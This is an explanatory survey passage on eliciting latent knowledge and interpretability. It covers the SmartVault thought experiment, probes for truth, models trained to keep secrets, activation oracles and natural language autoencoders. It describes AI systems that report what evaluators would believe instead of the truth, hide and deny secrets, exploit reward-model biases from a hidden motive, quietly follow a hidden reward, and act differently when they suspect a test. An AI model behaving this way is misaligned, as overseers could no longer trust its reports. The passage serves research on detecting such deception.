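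Their standard example is temperature. Take two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and call their detailed states X₁ and X₂. A summary Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, one chunk gives no further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either chunk alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

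Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Suppose a second observer makes the same predictions about the gas using a different summary, M, that also satisfies mediation. M must then contain everything the two chunks have in common. That includes the temperature, since it can be worked out from either chunk, so anyone who knows M can work out the temperature too.

The guarantee also fails without redundancy. The second observer might track every molecule in the first chunk instead of using a summary, which satisfies mediation trivially. A concept is therefore certain to translate only if it can be recovered from the first chunk alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone.

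The theorem proves less than the hypothesis claims. The observer who tracks every molecule could calculate the temperature but may never have any use for it. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or that an AI system would report it honestly. It also assumes that both observers make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts.

Natural latents don't always exist. Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour, so colour satisfies redundancy. But the patches also share the lighting, so they aren't independent given colour alone, and colour doesn't satisfy mediation. It is harder to say what the separate parts would be for flattery or a promising chess position.

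### How similar different models are

Most of the evidence on convergence compares models with one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models improve, their internal representations approach a single shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They took 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated

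agreement = number of pairs on both lists / 10.

Stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found the most striking support, though only for text models. They trained a translator between two models' embeddings without showing it the same text in both. Translated embeddings had a similarity of up to 0.96 to the correct ones, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. For most pairs of models, the translator correctly matched over 90% of about 8,000 shuffled texts. It was much less reliable on hospital records, where the share it matched ranged from 1% for one pair of models to 100% for another.

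The evidence across text and images has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, recalculated the scores, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

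Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, replied that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection even the nearest image may not be very similar. When they increased the collection to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a photo of a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Two language models or two vision models still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the upward trend when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

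*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' agreement about which items are related extends to the overall layout, and confirmed that their agreement about distances is much weaker. Among language models alone, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement on the broad layout and weaker agreement among close neighbours. So models seem to share broad categories, but they agree least on fine distinctions, where a new word would be most useful.

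### How similar models are to people

Even complete agreement between models would not show that people share their concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how 21 language models and people describe abstract concepts. The models relied more on associations between words and less on feelings and inner states than people did. Their descriptions resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's, and model size did not explain the gap.

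Other results are more favourable to convergence. According to *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models come closer to human ratings of meaning on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). These exceptions make sense if models get most of their concepts from text, and they suggest that closing some gaps may require different training rather than larger models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study of more than 75 vision models, which similarly found that training data and objectives mattered far more than model size.

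Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines exceed human ability, because people will then lack the concepts behind what the machines do. But superhuman ability may not always require new concepts, since AlphaZero's play may rest largely on new combinations of familiar ideas. Communication with people could also become harder if models grow more like each other than like us. A word such as "lack" would then work on more and more models, and one model's approval of another's description would be weak evidence that a person could understand it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, notes that most work still concentrates on concepts people readily understand.

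## The diamond in the vault: asking an AI system what its questioner cannot check

Researchers could check what the new words did, for instance by counting the sentences in an answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which an AI system knows something important and the person asking cannot check its answer. Its thought experiment is about the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond.

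An AI system operates the vault's locks and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The owner has to judge by the video because the actions are too complicated for her to follow.

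A plan that fools the camera then looks as good as a plan that protects the diamond. A thief might leave a convincing fake, or the system itself might cover the lens with a picture. No part of the system has to aim at deceiving the owner, since the search just favours plans whose videos look good. But the predictor could hardly get the video right unless its calculations took the fake or the picture into account. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. To extract it, they would add a reporter, a component that can read the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

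The owner could still fail to learn what she needs to know for three reasons. The reporter may say that the diamond is there although the predictor's calculations show that it has gone. The reporter may answer honestly, but the owner may never ask whether somebody has copied the access codes. Or the predictor may use concepts so different from hers that nothing in its calculations corresponds simply to "diamond". An experiment on one of these failures may show little about the others.

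### Two reporters with the same score

Let s be the predictor's internal picture of a case, and v(s) the video it predicts. Training might produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* converts the internal picture into human terms, so its answer is T(s).
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, so its answer is H(v(s)).

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
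|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

People can answer reliably only in the first three cases, so only those can go into the training data. In all three, T(s) = H(v(s)), so both reporters answer correctly and get the same training score. They differ in the fourth case, the one the owner needs a reporter for, where the human simulator tells her only what she would have concluded herself. If people label some of the training cases wrongly, the human simulator gets the better score, because it reproduces their mistakes.

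Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They define an honest answer to a question about some fact Y as the value that the system's own model makes most probable:

honest answer = the y with the highest P_system(Y = y | what the system observes).

An evaluator can't see this probability, so it can only reward answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally will give the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator. For example, a system might learn to judge computer code from engineers' labels. "Is this code correct?" and "Would an engineer call it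 correct?" have the same answer until someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice.

The second theorem shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how often. It also applies only to training methods that treat all equally capable systems alike. A method that favours simpler systems, or that examines how a system computes its answers, might do better.

### Why translating may be the harder job

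Some mismatches between the owner's concepts and the predictor's are easy to handle. The owner might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The translator has to find the points that contain the diamond and name the place. If the predictor tracks atoms instead, the translator also has to recognise which arrangements of atoms are diamonds and which are good fakes.

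Christiano and colleagues think such neat mismatches are unlikely and worry more about messy ones. A large network may do some of its calculations in ways that match no human concept at any level of detail, which would make T long and complicated. The human simulator avoids this complexity because it needs only a model of how people reason and the predicted video, which the predictor has to produce anyway. The model of human reasoning stays the same size however large the predictor becomes.

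A system like this could still use the word "diamond" flawlessly, because it could predict what people would say about diamonds without using the concept to predict anything else. So fluent answers don't show that the system and its questioner share the concept. If machine concepts converge with human ones, T might be fairly short, but the two reporters would still get the same score in training.

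### Three remedies and how each could fail

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a conceivable predictor for which the method would produce the wrong reporter. A successful counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work on real systems.

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tampers with the camera in a way that would fool other people, and labels the case truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will mislabel such cases, but it could avoid these errors by imitating an extremely careful viewer instead. If a person could exploit any of 100 software flaws, this reporter checks for all 100. It fails only when the system uses something no human knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors.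 AI assistants could teach the operator more, but the reporter could then imitate a viewer with the same education. Teaching people everything the predictor knows might also take far more computing power than training the predictor did.

The second remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, so that training minimises

errors + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With a small predictor this should favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. As the predictor grows, though, the translator may have to grow with it. At some size the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and the penalty starts to favour the wrong reporter.

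The third remedy uses the order in which the predictor computes things. It has to determine that a thief takes the diamond before it can determine what the camera shows afterwards, so penalising reporters that rely on late results should favour one that reads off the theft directly. The counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged it, the owner is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet determined whether he will take it. A reporter can answer sooner if it reports that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds either that this is true or that the owner will believe it.

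"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was more hopeful about comparing a reporter's answers across many similar cases. If the reporter always mentions tampering when it is visible but never in nearly identical cases where it is hidden, people have a reason to be suspicious. A bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but that might take more computation than answering honestly. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method with a full guarantee exists.

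### Searching for truth inside the model

A reporter that learns from human labels may learn what people would say. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without the labels. They gave language models pairs of statements, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No", and recorded the internal activations for each. They then looked for a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability, that made this sum small:

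[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. They also remained accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

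In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that properties other than truth also fit the formula. A probe could detect any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city. If the question does, the probe gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0, and otherwise it does the reverse. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 with complete confidence, so the formula gives zero even though the probe detects only cities. In one experiment, they added the word "banana" or "shed" to questions at random, and the method often found a probe for the added word. In another, they included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method tended to find a probe for her opinion.

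The result with Alice is a problem for the vault's owner. Answers that describe what a person would believe after watching the video are just as consistent as answers that describe what happened, so the owner can't use consistency alone to tell the human simulator from the direct translator.

Alex Mallen and colleagues ran a more direct test in the same year. They trained models to make systematic errors on subjects such as arithmetic when the prompt contained the name "Bob", and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on correct answers in Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well the probe separated true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than any used to train the probe.

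This is good evidence that a model can contain the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that someone can extract the right answer. But the experiment tests only the case in which the system doesn't report an answer it contains, because the researchers chose the questions and everyone involved understands what a sum is. The name "Bob" also triggered the quirk the models had learned, whereas no keyword would mark the cases in which a vault's reporter went wrong.

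### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A second followed instructions in a simple code but refused to reveal them. A third gave advice suited to a woman or to a man while claiming to know nothing about the user's gender. The researchers first confirmed that the models could use their secrets about as well as ordinary models given the information in the prompt.

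A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. In the most effective technique, which was also one of the simplest, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, the model wrote the user's next line instead of its own. These techniques recovered the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Nearly every technique failed to recover the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, although asking in another language helped.

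The researchers' success probably depends on how the models learned to keep secrets. The models were trained to refuse when replying as an assistant, and the researchers got around this by changing who seemed to be speaking or how the reply began. These methods might not work as well on a model with a more general tendency to conceal something.

Tools that read the models' internal activity helped less. A model can refuse a direct request for its secret without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. The tools worked better on ordinary requests that required the model to use the secret. Interviewers learn more from nurses by asking about a particular case than by asking about their methods, perhaps for a similar reason. An earlier draft of the study overstated how well the tools worked because the models had been trained on little except their secrets, which left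 unusually clear traces in the activations. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess between two genders, so chance alone would give 50% accuracy, and five guesses at each coded instruction. So this too tests a case in which the system doesn't say what it knows. An auditor who didn't suspect that the model was tracking gender would have had no reason to ask about it.

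### Putting questions to the activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something closer to the vault's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that reads another model's activations and answers ordinary questions about them. They trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions a model had received and which words came just before or after the activations. The training included no models with secrets.

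On the secret-word models, which had the hardest of the three secrets, the oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On the coded instructions it reached 59%, compared with 52%, but the researchers did much better by writing the start of the reply. The oracle also gave an answer even when the activations didn't contain one, and it was often wrong.

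Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filtered out wrong answers by asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of its guesses at the secret words were right. With it, 94.3% were right, but the oracle gave an answer for only 19.4% of the items. It therefore got 18% of all items right (0.943 × 0.194), less than half as many as without the filter. That may be a good trade for an auditor who has to act on each answer, but the lack of an answer is weak evidence that a model holds no hidden information.

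A tool that describes a model's activations may also give a right answer from its own knowledge rather than the model's. Suppose the model reads a sentence about Sweden, and the tool reports that the currency is the krona. The tool may have worked out from the activations that the sentence was about Sweden, and supplied the krona itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a model the original text and no activations. On six sets of questions from earlier studies, it got 64% right on average, the same as a trained tool that read the activations. With a second model, using the text alone scored higher, 68% to 61%. When the tool knew something that the model it was describing didn't, it often made up an answer from its own knowledge.

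This resembles the human simulator. A tool that reconstructs the system's input and then reports what anyone would conclude from it can't reveal a fake diamond to the owner. The secret-word experiments are better in this respect because the word appeared nowhere in the text.

### Explanations without a question

An oracle still depends on someone asking the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs none. One copy of a model, the verbaliser V, turns a list of activations h into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to recover the activations. The researchers train both to minimise the average of

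‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. Nobody has to know what the activations mean. The text captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The method revealed something the researchers hadn't thought to ask about. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one conversation before any plausible clue had appeared. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

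Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a more controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. For an earlier study, a team that included some of the same researchers had trained the model on made-up documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The team then trained it to exploit those biases. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An AI auditor had to discover the common reason behind many such habits. Auditors with the tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

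The comparison is encouraging, but the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It also worked only at the right depth in the network. A version for a later layer never mentioned reward models, and the researchers knew from earlier work on the same model which layer to choose. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it inherited whatever that model learned from the made-up documents. This makes it harder to tell whether the model was using that knowledge when it suggested the chocolate, though it doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to find out what the model knows.

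The researchers also used the explanations to find out whether Claude suspected that it was being tested. In one test of whether it would do damage while coding, the explanations suggested this suspicion in 16% of transcripts, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% for real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if an explanation at any one of 50 sampled points mentioned a test, so these percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

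Nobody can directly check whether an AI system believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change that belief and see whether the tool's reports of it changed too. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic generally reduced the reports, but this would also happen if the tool were just guessing from the text. Changing the system's activations is a better check. Adding a pattern associated with being tested increased the reports, and subtracting it reduced them.

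Another experiment showed that an explanation can capture something the model uses. Researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the explanation of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations, it gave odd numbers much more often.

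### When the explanation is false

The explanations also contain many false statements. One explanation, produced while Claude was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several points in a text. They could establish this only for claims about the text, and a false claim about what the model believed would be much harder to catch.

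The training method helps to explain the errors, since it rewards a text for identifying the activations, even if some of its statements are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested identification and truth separately. A true account always beat accounts of other activations. But against a fluent account of the same activations with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction already missed the original activations by 22 degrees. A one-word error therefore hardly affects the score, and training does little to remove it.

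More training may make matters worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high rate of false claims that stayed roughly level. Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of these errors by training for explanations that describe a range of possible activations rather than a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed extensions that let the tool use activations from several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims. They tested whether explanations could reveal knowledge the model hadn't stated, or show that it had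 made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell.

For now, these explanations are most useful as leads. The explanation that pointed to faulty Russian training data was convincing because the researchers found the data. The vault's owner may have no independent way to check what the AI system tells them.

### When there is no word for the answer

None of these experiments tests what happens when the system and the questioner share no concept for the answer. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a guess, so they hide things they can name, such as a common word or a user's gender. Friedl and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They note that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

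Tools that produce text may be especially likely to miss such a concept. A verbaliser has to describe it in existing words, and can leave it out if the rest of the text is enough for a good reconstruction. The text did not capture between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations. Much of that may be unimportant detail, but the reconstruction score can't show whether it also includes something English has no word for. The AlphaZero study came closer to testing this, because ideas that nobody could name could still be checked against the program's moves.

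Researchers could build a similar test for language models by inventing a field of knowledge with its own categories and training a model to use those categories without ever naming them. They could then give the tool's explanations to people who had not been taught the field. If those people could sort new examples correctly, the tool would have given them a concept they lacked. If they could only repeat the explanations, the owner of the vault should not rely on the tool to learn about a kind of theft she has never imagined.
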